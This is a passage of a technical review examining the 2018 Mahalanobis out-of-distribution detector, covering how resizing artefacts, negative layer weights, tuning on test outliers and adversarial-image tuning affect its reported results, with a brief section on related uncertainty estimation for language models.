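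To test this, Tack and colleagues built a detector that uses no neural network. It measures an image's total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, and compares it with the average over the training images:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \big(x^{(i)}-x^{(j)}\big)^2, \qquad s(x) = \Big|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{TV}(x_n)\Big| .$$

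An image counts as an outlier if $s(x)$ is large, meaning the image is much rougher or smoother than usual. Tack and colleagues also made new versions of the two outlier sets with a standard resizing function. The table gives AUROCs from their experiments with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The rotation detector is a network trained to recognise how far an image has been turned, and CSI is the method Tack and colleagues propose. In these experiments, both were trained without class labels.

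| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, fixed | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, no network | 95.70 | 44.13 | 90.53 | 52.76 |
| Rotation detector | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| Softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

This simple pixel statistic beat the softmax confidence of a trained network on the original LSUN images but was no better than chance on the fixed sets. Softmax confidence, which comes from the end of the network, performed only 3.2 and 0.9 percentage points worse on the fixed sets, so the artefacts probably contributed little to its performance.

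Averaged features from an early layer are much closer to a pixel statistic than to a softmax output. Early filters respond to sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so a noisy image will shift their averages. The DeepFool result also fits this explanation. Every set on which Lee and colleagues found that the early blocks did well contains images with unnatural pixel-level changes, from either faulty resizing or an attack. The pattern was different on SVHN, whose images have neither kind of change.

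However, Tack and colleagues did not measure Mahalanobis scores layer by layer, so the size of the effect is unknown. Their fixed sets also contain different pictures, which could explain some of the drop for the trained detectors. The new LSUN images come from LSUN's training set, and the new ImageNet images come from a 30-class subset, without four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. The artefacts are probably a large part of the reason why early layers detect these two sets so well, but they may not be the only reason. Repeating the block-by-block comparison on the fixed images would settle most of the question.

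It matters for the 2018 results as a whole whether early layers mainly detect resizing noise, because LSUN and TinyImageNet supply the outliers in twelve of the eighteen pairings. If they do, a regression trained on these sets will put weight on layers that may be of little use against cleanly resized photographs.

### What a negative weight does

Lee and colleagues describe no constraint that keeps the weights positive, although one would expect positive weights because a higher score is meant to indicate a more familiar image at every layer. Their code requires the scikit-learn library, whose standard logistic regression allows weights of either sign. A negative $\alpha_\ell$ means that closeness to a class mean at layer $\ell$ counts as evidence that the image is an outlier.

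This can happen when the outliers lie closer to the class means than ID images do, as a bland image might at an early layer. The regression then correctly treats a high score at this layer as evidence of an outlier. But because the relationship is linear, the further an image lies from the class means, the more this layer's score counts towards classifying it as ID.

Negative weights can also arise because the layers' scores are correlated. Lee and colleagues say that the regression protects the detector from ineffective layers because it would give them weights near zero. This holds for a layer whose score is unrelated to the outliers and to the other layers' scores, but not necessarily when the layers' scores are correlated.

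Suppose we rescale the scores of two layers so that each has a standard deviation of 1, both among ID images and among outliers, and that the scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each group. Outliers score one standard deviation lower than ID images at the first layer, and the same as ID images at the second. The second layer alone is then useless, with an AUROC of 50%. If the scores are Gaussian, the best weights are nevertheless

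$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\ \alpha_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}2.8\\ -2.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

With these weights, the AUROC rises from 76% for the first layer alone to 88%. The second layer helps distinguish the causes of a low first score. For example, an image with a cluttered background might score low at both layers whether or not it is an outlier. Subtracting most of the second score removes this shared variation and leaves the part that differs between outliers and other images.

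The gain depends on new outliers resembling those used in the regression. Dividing both weights by 2.8 gives 1 and −0.8, which ranks images in the same order. Suppose an image from another source scores three standard deviations below the ID average at the first layer and five below at the second. Its combined score relative to the average ID image is $-3 + 0.8\times 5 = 1$, so the detector rates it as more familiar than the average ID image, even though it is far below average at both layers.

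Each layer's input perturbation is designed to raise that layer's own score, so it lowers the combined score when the layer has a negative weight. The regression can adjust for this because it is fitted to scores computed after the perturbation, but the perturbation no longer serves its intended purpose at that layer.

Restricting the weights to zero or above would rule out these cases. In the two-layer example, the second layer would get a weight of zero and the AUROC would fall back to 76%. This might be a good trade when the future outliers are unknown.

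### Layer-wise distances in language models

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar regression, with a different kind of label, to predict whether a language model's answer is likely to be wrong. The method computes a Mahalanobis distance at every layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's response, then averages each layer's distances over the response to get one number per layer.

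A text generator has no fixed list of classes, so each layer has a single mean, computed from the tokens of responses that met a quality criterion. For some question-answering datasets, the criterion was an exact match with the reference answer. Selecting good responses raised the prediction rejection ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. This ratio is 0 if rejecting the most uncertain answers first works no better than rejecting at random, and 1 if it works as well as possible.

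The best layer varied here too. Middle layers usually did best, but for one of the two models the last layer was best on two datasets. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore feed the distances from all layers into a linear regression. They were concerned that strong correlations between layers would cause overfitting, so they first reduce the distances to ten principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the distances. They also estimate the means and fit the regression on separate parts of the training data, then re-estimate the means on all of it.

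In the 2018 detector, the label records where an image came from, so a CIFAR-10 image that the classifier gets wrong still counts as a positive example. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead train the regression to predict the quality of the answer, and a wrong answer to an ordinary question counts as a bad case. Their method therefore needs no outlier dataset, but it needs reference answers or some other judgement of quality. On most datasets, a few hundred examples with quality scores were nearly as good as several thousand.

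The fitted weights still depend on the data used to fit them. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested this by training on all datasets but one and evaluating on the one left out. They used a variant that subtracts the distance to a background collection of text and adds the probability of the response as an input. With TruthfulQA left out, the variant's prediction rejection ratio on that dataset fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 that the probability of the response achieves without training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the ratio fell only from 0.816 to 0.681, well above the 0.405 for the probability alone.

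## Tuning on the outliers used for testing

For their main results, Lee and colleagues chose the noise magnitude and layer weights using images from the same datasets that supplied the test outliers, because the best values depend on the outliers. Detectors with settings chosen this way can be called outlier-tuned.

### One detector for each pairing

For each pairing of a trained classifier with an outlier set, Lee and colleagues built a validation set of 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers. For each candidate value of $\varepsilon$, they used logistic regression to fit a set of weights $\alpha$ to the layer scores of these images. They then tested the combination of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ that performed best in nested cross-validation.

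The test then uses other images from the same two datasets. Each pairing is tuned separately, so the eighteen pairings produce eighteen detectors. The ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 has three, for SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN. These share the same network, class means and covariance matrices, but each has its own $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$.

Keeping the validation and test images separate protects against overfitting to individual images. That risk was already small, because the regression fits only a few weights to 2,000 labelled examples. The protocol should therefore give a fair estimate of how well a detector would do on more images from the same outlier set.

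Keeping the tuning images separate from the test images doesn't protect against quirks that a whole dataset shares, such as the resizing noise in LSUN. A thousand LSUN images are probably enough for the regression to give more weight to the layers that respond to this noise, and the test images contain it too.

Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN on the same pairings, using the same eleven values of $\varepsilon$ and four temperatures (1, 10, 100 and 1,000), for a total of 44 possible settings. Hsu and colleagues describe the original ODIN procedure as choosing the setting with the highest TNR at 95% TPR on the validation images. They object to this as well, because it tunes the detector to the same metric that the benchmark uses for evaluation.

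The ODIN results in the 2018 paper contain a likely example. For the ResNet trained on SVHN, with LSUN as the outliers, tuning raised the TNR from the 74.3% of plain softmax confidence to 77.3%, but the AUROC fell from 91.6% to 89.4%. The candidate values included a temperature of 1 and a step of zero, which together reproduce softmax confidence exactly, so the tuning seems to have traded some AUROC for a higher TNR.

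### What the refinements added on SVHN

Lee and colleagues tested the two refinements separately on one pairing, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers.

| Detector | Chosen with SVHN images | TNR at 95% TPR (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | nothing | 32.47 | 89.88 |
| Plain final-layer score | nothing | 54.51 | 93.92 |
| ODIN | temperature, $\varepsilon$ | 86.55 | 96.65 |
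| Mahalanobis, layer ensemble only | $\alpha$ | 91.45 | 98.37 |
| Mahalanobis, input perturbation only | $\varepsilon$ | 92.26 | 98.30 |
| Mahalanobis, both | $\varepsilon$, $\alpha$ | 96.42 | 99.14 |

The plain final-layer score has nothing to tune, yet it flags 22 percentage points more of the house numbers than softmax confidence does, which is good evidence that the Mahalanobis distance itself is useful. On the same network with TinyImageNet as the outliers, the Mahalanobis distance also did better than softmax confidence and Euclidean distance to the class means.

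But the plain score is 32 points behind outlier-tuned ODIN. The Mahalanobis detector overtakes ODIN only when its settings are also chosen on SVHN images. ODIN without its refinements is just softmax confidence, so the table also shows how much each score gains from its refinements. Softmax confidence gains 54 points and the Mahalanobis score gains 42. Switching from softmax confidence to the Mahalanobis score adds less, 22 points without refinements and 10 with them.

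Some of the 42-point gain may come from perturbing the input or using several layers, with almost any sensible settings, rather than from tuning on outliers. To separate the two effects, the table would need more rows in which $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ were fixed without using SVHN.

The two refinements also probably catch many of the same images. The plain score misses 45.5% of the house numbers. It misses 7.7% with the perturbation alone, 8.6% with the ensemble alone, and 3.6% with both. If each refinement removed the same fraction of misses whether or not the other was present, the combination would miss only about 1.5%.

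Part of the ensemble's 37-point gain may depend on fitting its layer weights on house-number images. If an early layer does rank these images as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images, its weight should be negative, which the regression can learn only from labelled outliers.

The exact size of these gains is also uncertain because a later paper reports different TNRs. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, used the trained networks that Lee and colleagues had released. For this pairing, they list the same AUROCs as Lee and colleagues for softmax confidence, ODIN and the full Mahalanobis detector, but quite different TNRs of 50.5%, 70.3% and 87.8%, respectively. The three detectors still rank in the same order. It is not clear why the TNRs differ when the AUROCs agree.

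### Results on all eighteen pairings

Averaged over the eighteen pairings, the outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector has a TNR of 94.7% at 95% TPR, compared with 72.0% for outlier-tuned ODIN and 48.1% for softmax confidence. These averages, like those in the table below, are calculated from the individual results that Lee and colleagues report. Each row of the table covers six pairings.

| Training set | Softmax confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
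|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.1 | 84.6 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| SVHN | 76.3 | 79.4 | 99.2 |

The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on every pairing, but by very different margins. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and LSUN as the outliers, its TNR was 97.2% and ODIN's was 96.2%. When the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the Mahalanobis detector's TNR was 91.4% and ODIN's was 41.2%. The Mahalanobis detector's lowest TNR was 82.5%, for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet on SVHN. Its AUROC was at least 97.2% on every pairing, so it hardly shows which pairings were difficult.

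The resizing noise may have widened the lead over ODIN. For the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the lead averages 29 points on TinyImageNet and LSUN, but only 14 points on SVHN. We would expect this difference if the layer ensemble were picking up noise in early layers, which ODIN cannot do because it uses only the softmax output. But the noise can't explain the whole lead, because the Mahalanobis detector also led by 25 points with the DenseNet and 19 with the ResNet when the networks were trained on SVHN and the outliers were ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

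### Unknown outliers

Anyone who deploys the CIFAR-10 ResNet has to choose one of its three detectors before an unfamiliar image arrives. The right choice depends on whether that image will be a house number, a TinyImageNet object or an LSUN scene, and a user who knew that in advance would have much less need for a detector.

Lee and colleagues raise this objection to ODIN themselves, writing that tuning on outliers is "often impossible" because the outliers are not known beforehand. Yet they tuned their own detector on LSUN for one of the headline results in the same introduction, a rise in TNR from ODIN's 45.6% to 90.9% for the CIFAR-100 ResNet on LSUN.

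Later authors raise the same objection to both detectors. Hsu and colleagues argue that the space of possible images is too large for any sample of outliers to cover, so any choice of sample is likely to bias the result. Sastry and Oore say more cautiously that in many applications one may not have access in advance to every kind of outlier that could occur.

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) consider adding a class called "None" to a classifier. It is unclear what this class should contain, since "None" could mean every possible arrangement of pixels or only natural photographs of other things. Either would be hard to represent with a finite set of examples. They also expect that a network would have to be far more complex to learn such a class. This need for complexity hardly arises for a detector with a few layer weights,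 but someone must still choose a source for the 1,000 outliers used to set those weights.

### A trained detector against untrained scores

Another complaint is that the comparison is unfair. Softmax confidence and the plain final-layer score use no outliers, whereas the full detector ends in a classifier trained to recognise images from one outlier set. Sastry and Oore distinguish ODIN, which uses outliers to tune its settings, from the Mahalanobis detector, which uses them to train an auxiliary classifier. Tuning ODIN involves selecting one of 44 combinations of settings, while tuning the Mahalanobis detector involves selecting one of eleven step sizes and then fitting a weight for every layer, which lets it adapt much more closely to the outliers it is given.

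Shafaei and colleagues trained ordinary networks to tell one image dataset from another, without using a distance or confidence score. The networks typically reached near-perfect accuracy on those two datasets within a few passes through the data, but they had only learned the differences between the two. A high TNR on an outlier set that also supplied the training examples is therefore weak evidence that a detector measures unfamiliarity in general.

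The comparison is loose, because those networks had far more parameters and usually learned from far more than 1,000 outliers. A detector that Quintanilha and colleagues proposed in 2019 is a closer parallel. It also trains a logistic regression on labelled outliers, but its inputs are the means and standard deviations of channel activations instead of Mahalanobis distances, and it doesn't perturb the image. According to Sastry and Oore, its results are comparable to those of the Mahalanobis detector. If so, much of the 94.7% may come from the labelled outliers and the intermediate layers, and less from the Mahalanobis distance.

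However, Lee and colleagues also found that their Mahalanobis detector outperformed LID, the nearest-neighbour method, in every outlier detection case they tested. As with adversarial images, the regression can't explain this advantage, though the input perturbation might explain part of it. This result and the plain score's lead over softmax confidence make it likely that the distance contributes something.

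### Other outliers than those in the validation set

Tuning on one outlier set would matter much less if the resulting settings worked on all the others. Hsu and colleagues mention the concern that they might not. Sastry and Oore go further and say that these auxiliary classifiers don't transfer between outlier sets or between networks, and that each combination of training set, outlier set and architecture therefore needs its own.

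Layer weights fitted for one network do not fit the other, because the DenseNet in these experiments has three dense blocks and the ResNet has four residual blocks. Whether settings transfer between outlier sets has to be tested, and may well depend on the sets. Weights fitted on LSUN will probably work on TinyImageNet, because both sets share the resizing noise, but there is less reason to expect them to work on SVHN.

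Shafaei and colleagues argue that evaluations with only two datasets tend to be too optimistic, and that a detector should be tested on a third dataset it was not tuned on. They warn that a method may otherwise learn the boundary between the training data and one outlier set, and have no basis for judging images unlike those in either set. Their experiments include ODIN but not the Mahalanobis detector, so they support the general concern but don't show how much the 2018 results would change.

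### How far the defences go

One defence is that Lee and colleagues followed an existing practice and tuned ODIN on the same outliers, so the 23-point average lead is not due to extra data. This answers the charge of unfairness towards ODIN fairly well, although the Mahalanobis detector could still benefit more from the same images. It does not justify the comparison with softmax confidence or help a user who has no outliers.

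A better defence is that Lee and colleagues did not rely on outlier tuning alone. They repeated the tuning with FGSM images in place of outliers and reported both sets of results side by side in their main table. Using FGSM images lowered detection performance very little on some pairings and a great deal on others. But it gives users without outliers a way to tune the detector, so it is inaccurate to say that the detector can't be used without them. Sastry and Oore come close to saying this in a table of methods, where they classify the detector as unable to work without knowledge of the test outliers.

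Outlier tuning can also be reasonable when the expected outliers are known. Shafaei and colleagues distinguish "known unknowns", the kinds of outliers one has already seen, from "unknown unknowns", the kinds one has not. They prefer methods that handle unknown unknowns because they assume that collecting a representative set of outliers is not always practical. It may be practical for a hospital that finds its chest X-ray classifier regularly receives misfiled scans of hands and knees. The hospital could collect a thousand of these scans, tune on them, and test on other misfiled scans. The 2018 protocol would then measure what the hospital wants to know, at least for this kind of error.

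Even then, the hospital should compare the detector with other methods that learn from labelled examples. An ordinary classifier trained to separate chest X-rays from X-rays of hands and knees might do just as well. The Mahalanobis detector would have the advantage of needing relatively few outliers and reusing a network the hospital already has.

For users who can collect some outliers but cannot anticipate all of them, Shafaei and colleagues recommend including as wide a variety of anomalies as possible and choosing a method that is unlikely to overfit to them. The 2018 experiments tune on one outlier set at a time, so they don't measure how well a single choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ would work on a mixture. A mixture might require compromises, because the regression assigns each layer a single weight, and the best weight could be positive for one kind of outlier and negative for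 another.

### Later papers that kept the outlier-tuned version

Outlier tuning continued after these criticisms, partly because later authors wanted results they could compare with the published ones. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combined the Mahalanobis detector with outlier exposure, which trains the network to spread its softmax output evenly over the classes for images from a large auxiliary collection. They added a second term to the training loss to keep the network's average confidence on ID images close to its training accuracy.

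Outlier exposure also learns from outliers, but it takes them from an auxiliary collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, which is separate from the outlier sets used for testing. It therefore doesn't need a sample of the outliers it will later have to detect.

When they added the Mahalanobis detector, however, Papadopoulos and colleagues went back to choosing $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights with a validation set of in-distribution images and outliers, as in the 2018 paper. They also used this set to tune the two weights in their training loss. They say they did this because the detector originally requires access to outliers. On the ResNet, the new training raised the TNR on all nine pairings, and the average rose from 96.0% to 97.4%. The largest gain was on LSUN with the CIFAR-100 network, from 90.9% to 95.6%.

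A second, stricter experiment in the same paper uses Sastry and Oore's detector, which records how strongly the channels of each layer vary together on the training images and flags an input whose values fall outside the recorded range. This detector needs no outliers, so Papadopoulos and colleagues chose their loss weights on a validation set that did not overlap with the test outliers. The new training raised the detector's average TNR on the same nine pairings from 94.8% to 97.6%, slightly above that of the outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector.

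Sastry and Oore compared their method with the outlier-tuned Mahalanobis detector. Over 24 combinations of network, training set and outlier set, they report that their method had a higher TNR in fifteen, about the same in six and a lower one in three. The largest shortfall was on the DenseNet trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, where their method's TNR was 80.4% against 96.8%. These results show that at least one other detector can score highly on most of the 2018 pairings without being tuned on the test outliers, although Sastry and Oore also found that theirs performs poorly when the outliers closely resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 images do for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

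## Tuning on adversarial images instead of outliers

A user who has no outliers to tune on can create negative examples by attacking in-distribution images. Lee and colleagues tried this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Across the eighteen pairings, the mean TNR at 95% TPR fell from 94.7% with outlier tuning to 86.2%. TNR barely fell for most pairings, but it fell by between 20 and 50 points for a few.

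### How the substitution works

The procedure keeps the eleven candidate values of $\varepsilon$ and the logistic regression, and changes only the negative examples. Each one starts as an ID image $x$ with true label $y$, which the attack changes using the gradient of the classifier's loss $\ell$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon_{\text{FGSM}}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(y, x)\big).$$

The attack size, $\varepsilon_{\text{FGSM}}$, is separate from the noise magnitude $\varepsilon$ that the detector later applies to every input. For each candidate $\varepsilon$, the regression learns weights that separate the original images from the attacked copies. This procedure uses no outlier set, so each network needs only one detector instead of the three that outlier tuning requires.

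Lee and colleagues describe this tuning set only briefly. They give more detail about their attack-detection experiments, in which they fitted the regression on a tenth of the test images and included a third kind of example, images with random noise added. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), who repeated these experiments in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, explain that the noisy images count as in-distribution. The regression should therefore learn to tolerate random noise and react to noise aimed at the classifier. They also tested these attack detectors on outliers, so their version of FGSM tuning probably included the noisy images. It is less clear whether the 2018 version did. The instructions for the released code, *deep Mahalanobis detector*, list commands for tuning on outliers and for detecting attacks, but none for tuning on FGSM images and testing on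 outliers.

The introduction of the 2018 paper describes this as tuning "only using in-distribution (training) samples" while maintaining performance. Every image in the tuning set does come from the ID dataset, but the tuning still needs negative examples, and it works only if attacked images affect the layer scores in roughly the way that real outliers do. The word "training" is also imprecise, because the images came from the test split, at least in the experiments on attacks.

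### Where the loss falls

The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, first with outlier tuning and then with FGSM tuning.

| Network and training set | SVHN | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.8 → 89.6 | 95.0 → 94.9 | 97.2 → 97.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 82.5 → 62.2 | 86.6 → 87.2 | 91.4 → 91.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.4 → 75.8 | 97.1 → 95.5 | 98.9 → 98.1 |
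| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.9 → 41.9 | 90.9 → 70.3 | 90.9 → 56.6 |

The networks trained on SVHN lose little. Their largest drop is from 98.4% to 94.1%, for the ResNet with CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

Five pairings account for about 95% of the total loss: all three for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, and SVHN for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. The other thirteen lose 0.6 points on average, which is too little to interpret because the outlier-tuned figures themselves vary by more than that between papers. For example, *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) lists a TNR of 77.5% for the outlier-tuned detector on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet with TinyImageNet, while Lee and colleagues report 86.6%.

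The ResNets did better than the DenseNets when tuned on outliers but worse when tuned on adversarial images. Averaged over nine pairings each, the ResNets fell from 96.0% to 81.3% and the DenseNets from 93.4% to 91.1%.

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as the outlier set, the plain final-layer score has a TNR of 54.5%. Adding both refinements raises it to 75.8% with FGSM tuning and to 96.4% with outlier tuning. So about half of the 42-point gain remains when tuning uses no SVHN images, and the other half seems to depend on using them.

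ODIN's mean TNR fell further after the switch, from 72.0% to 60.9%, so the Mahalanobis detector's average lead grew slightly, from 23 points to 25. ODIN has no layer weights, so a badly chosen step or temperature can hurt its detection by itself. Lee and colleagues cite the DenseNet trained on SVHN as a case where FGSM-tuned ODIN does poorly compared with softmax confidence, but their table gives identical figures for the two, presumably because the tuning chose a temperature of 1 and a step of zero. A clearer example is the CIFAR-100 ResNet with SVHN as the outliers, where ODIN flagged 12.2% of them and softmax confidence flagged 20.3%.

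### Two claims about the FGSM-tuned detector

Lee and colleagues remark that their detector, tuned without outliers, "even outperforms ODIN validated with OOD". This is true of the averages, 86.2% against 72.0%, and of fifteen individual pairings. By TNR it fails on the other three, all with SVHN as the outlier set:

| Network and training set | Mahalanobis, FGSM-tuned | ODIN, outlier-tuned |
|---|---|---|
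| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 41.9 | 62.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 62.2 | 70.6 |

The CIFAR-100 ResNet with LSUN is a fourth exception by AUROC, with 82.3% for the Mahalanobis detector and 85.6% for ODIN. SVHN is the outlier set in four of the eighteen pairings, and the claim fails on three of those four.

They also say that when both detectors are tuned on FGSM images, theirs "still outperforms the baseline and ODIN consistently". It does so on all eighteen pairings by TNR and AUROC, but not by AUPR-in, which the supplement also reports. AUPR-in is the area under the precision–recall curve with ID images as the positives. Precision is the share of accepted images that really are ID, and recall is the TPR. By this measure, the Mahalanobis detector does worse than both softmax confidence and ODIN on the CIFAR-100 ResNet with two of the outlier sets. With TinyImageNet,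 it scores 76.8%, compared with 79.7% for softmax confidence and 84.5% for ODIN. With LSUN, the figures are 70.3%, 77.6% and 82.1%.

AUPR-in and TNR at 95% TPR can diverge because AUPR-in also covers strict thresholds, at which the detector accepts only the most familiar-looking images. A low AUPR-in alongside a reasonable TNR suggests that a fair number of outliers score near the top. A negative layer weight could be the cause, but this is a guess because Lee and colleagues do not report the weights.

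### How well the results repeat

When Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the experiments, their outlier-tuned AUROCs came within 0.2 points of the 2018 figures on every pairing. Their FGSM-tuned results came within 2.3 points for the three DenseNets and the SVHN ResNet, but did not agree for the other two ResNets. The table compares AUROCs, with the softmax confidence from the 2018 paper for reference.

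| ResNet trained on | Outliers | Softmax confidence | FGSM-tuned, Lee and colleagues | FGSM-tuned, Kamoi and Kobayashi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 95.5 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 91.0 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 84.4 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 77.2 | 87.9 | 76.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8 | 82.3 | 65.4 |

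The differences go in both directions, so a worse implementation in the second set of experiments can't alone explain them. In three of the six rows, the repeated result falls below softmax confidence, which needs no tuning. The result of one run of FGSM tuning is therefore a fairly poor predictor of the next, at least for these two networks.

Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a simpler score that ignores the classes and measures the distance to the mean of all the training images. With outlier tuning, it performs almost as well as the original. With FGSM tuning, the two scores differ widely on SVHN. The simpler score's AUROC was about 21 points higher for the CIFAR-10 ResNet (88.4% against 67.5%) and about 15 points lower for the CIFAR-100 ResNet (78.4% against 93.2%).

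### Transfer to other attacks

FGSM tuning is more naturally used to detect other kinds of attack. Lee and colleagues fitted the detector on FGSM images and tested it on three attacks absent from the fitting data: DeepFool; the basic iterative method (BIM), which applies FGSM repeatedly in smaller steps; and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves an optimisation problem that penalises large changes to the image.

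Transfer to BIM was nearly complete. The AUROC was at least 95.4% on all six networks and never more than 1.8 points below that of a detector fitted on BIM images. Transfer to the Carlini–Wagner attack was also good, with a loss of at most 5.4 points.

DeepFool on the ResNets was the exception, with the AUROC falling from 91.57% to 78.06% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and from 95.73% to 72.20% on the SVHN ResNet. On the DenseNets it fell by at most 2 points. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found large drops on both ResNets, to 80.6% and 73.9%, so this failure seems reproducible, unlike the results on outliers.

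The Mahalanobis detector still transferred better than its competitors in most cases. It beat LID, the nearest-neighbour method, on all eighteen combinations of network and unseen attack. LID's AUROC for BIM on the CIFAR-100 ResNet dropped from 96.89% to 55.82% when that attack was unseen. A third detector combined softmax confidence with an estimate of how densely the training data surround an input. Fitted on FGSM images from the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it had an AUROC of 3.10% on BIM, so it almost always rated attacked images as more normal than real ones. Fitted on BIM images, it reached 96.80%. The two attacks evidently push at least one of these two measures in opposite directions, even though BIM is built from FGSM steps. But this detector beat the Mahalanobis detector for DeepFool on the SVHN ResNet, at 84.30% against 72.20%.

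The claim that FGSM tuning generalises to more complex attacks holds reasonably well for the attacks Lee and colleagues tested. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the Mahalanobis detector was the best method on FGSM and BIM images but did less well on types of attack that the 2018 paper did not include.

### Why FGSM images may be a poor substitute for SVHN

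An FGSM image is a familiar picture with an unfamiliar perturbation added, so we should not expect it to affect every layer in the same way as an unperturbed picture of something unfamiliar, such as a house number.

SVHN images and FGSM images look similar at the last layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the features of both vary more than those of CIFAR-10 images, even along the low-variance directions that are weighted most heavily in the Mahalanobis distance. The mismatch is thus more likely to come from the earlier layers or the choice of $\varepsilon$.

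One hypothesis is that the earlier layers are sensitive to fine-grained noise. FGSM can add such noise by moving neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. The resized TinyImageNet and LSUN images also contain pixel-level noise, but SVHN images do not. A regression that has learned to rely on these layers would therefore do well on TinyImageNet and LSUN but badly on SVHN. The hypothesis also fits the good results when SVHN is the training set, if photographs of objects tend to contain more fine detail than house numbers do.

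Some of the evidence is against this explanation. The CIFAR-100 ResNet loses 21 points on TinyImageNet and 34 on LSUN when tuned on adversarial images instead of outliers, even though the images in both datasets are noisy. If the tuning set included images with random noise as positive examples, training would have pushed the regression to ignore noise in general.

Sastry and Oore ran the outlier-tuned detector on cropped versions of the two sets, which avoid the resizing. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the TNR was 98.8% on resized LSUN and 81.3% on cropped LSUN, and 97.1% on resized TinyImageNet and 92.0% on cropped TinyImageNet. The noise probably makes the resized outliers easier to detect, though cropping also changes what the images show. Testing FGSM-tuned detectors on the cropped sets would be a better check of the hypothesis.

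There is firmer evidence that an input to the regression can help detect outliers but hurt detection after FGSM tuning. Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the layer scores. With outlier tuning on SVHN, this raised the AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 99.1% to 99.4%. With FGSM tuning, it lowered the AUROC from 67.5% to 38.2%, well below chance. They attribute the drop to the attack's direct manipulation of the softmax output, from which ODIN's score is computed. The addition did not always hurt detection, since on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet it raised the AUROC on SVHN from 89.5% to 94.6%.

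Tuning $\varepsilon$ on adversarial images may also be a problem. Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how the perturbation changes the Mahalanobis distance on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. Small steps moved SVHN images closer to the class means by more than they moved CIFAR-10 images, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues had found for ODIN. At larger steps, the SVHN images overshot. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, their mean distance was well above its original value, while that of the CIFAR-10 images was still below. On this pairing, the perturbation seems to help mainly because the outliers overshoot, not because gradients are steeper at ID images. The pattern differed between networks and datasets, and in some cases the perturbation did not help. An $\varepsilon$ chosen on FGSM images will suit SVHN only if the FGSM images overshoot at about the same step size.

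### When FGSM images are too easy to detect

FGSM images may also be too easy to detect to be of much use for tuning. Detectors fitted on them reached AUROCs between 99.62% and 99.94% on the six networks. If many settings separate the validation images almost perfectly, there is little basis for choosing among those settings, even though their performance on real outliers may differ greatly.

Suppose a detector uses two layers whose scores are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. FGSM images score 6 below the ID average at the first layer and 1 below it at the second. The real outliers score like ID images at the first layer and 3 below the ID average at the second.

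| Weights on the two layers | AUROC on FGSM images | AUROC on the outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 1 (best for FGSM images) | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 1 and 1 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 0 and 1 (best for the outliers) | 76% | 98% |

A validation set of a couple of thousand images could hardly distinguish the first two rows, yet they differ by 29 points on the outliers. The final choice might then depend on which images were sampled. This could explain why FGSM tuning gave such different results in two sets of experiments on the same kinds of network. One could test this hypothesis by repeating the tuning with different random samples and measuring how much the layer weights and $\varepsilon$ change.

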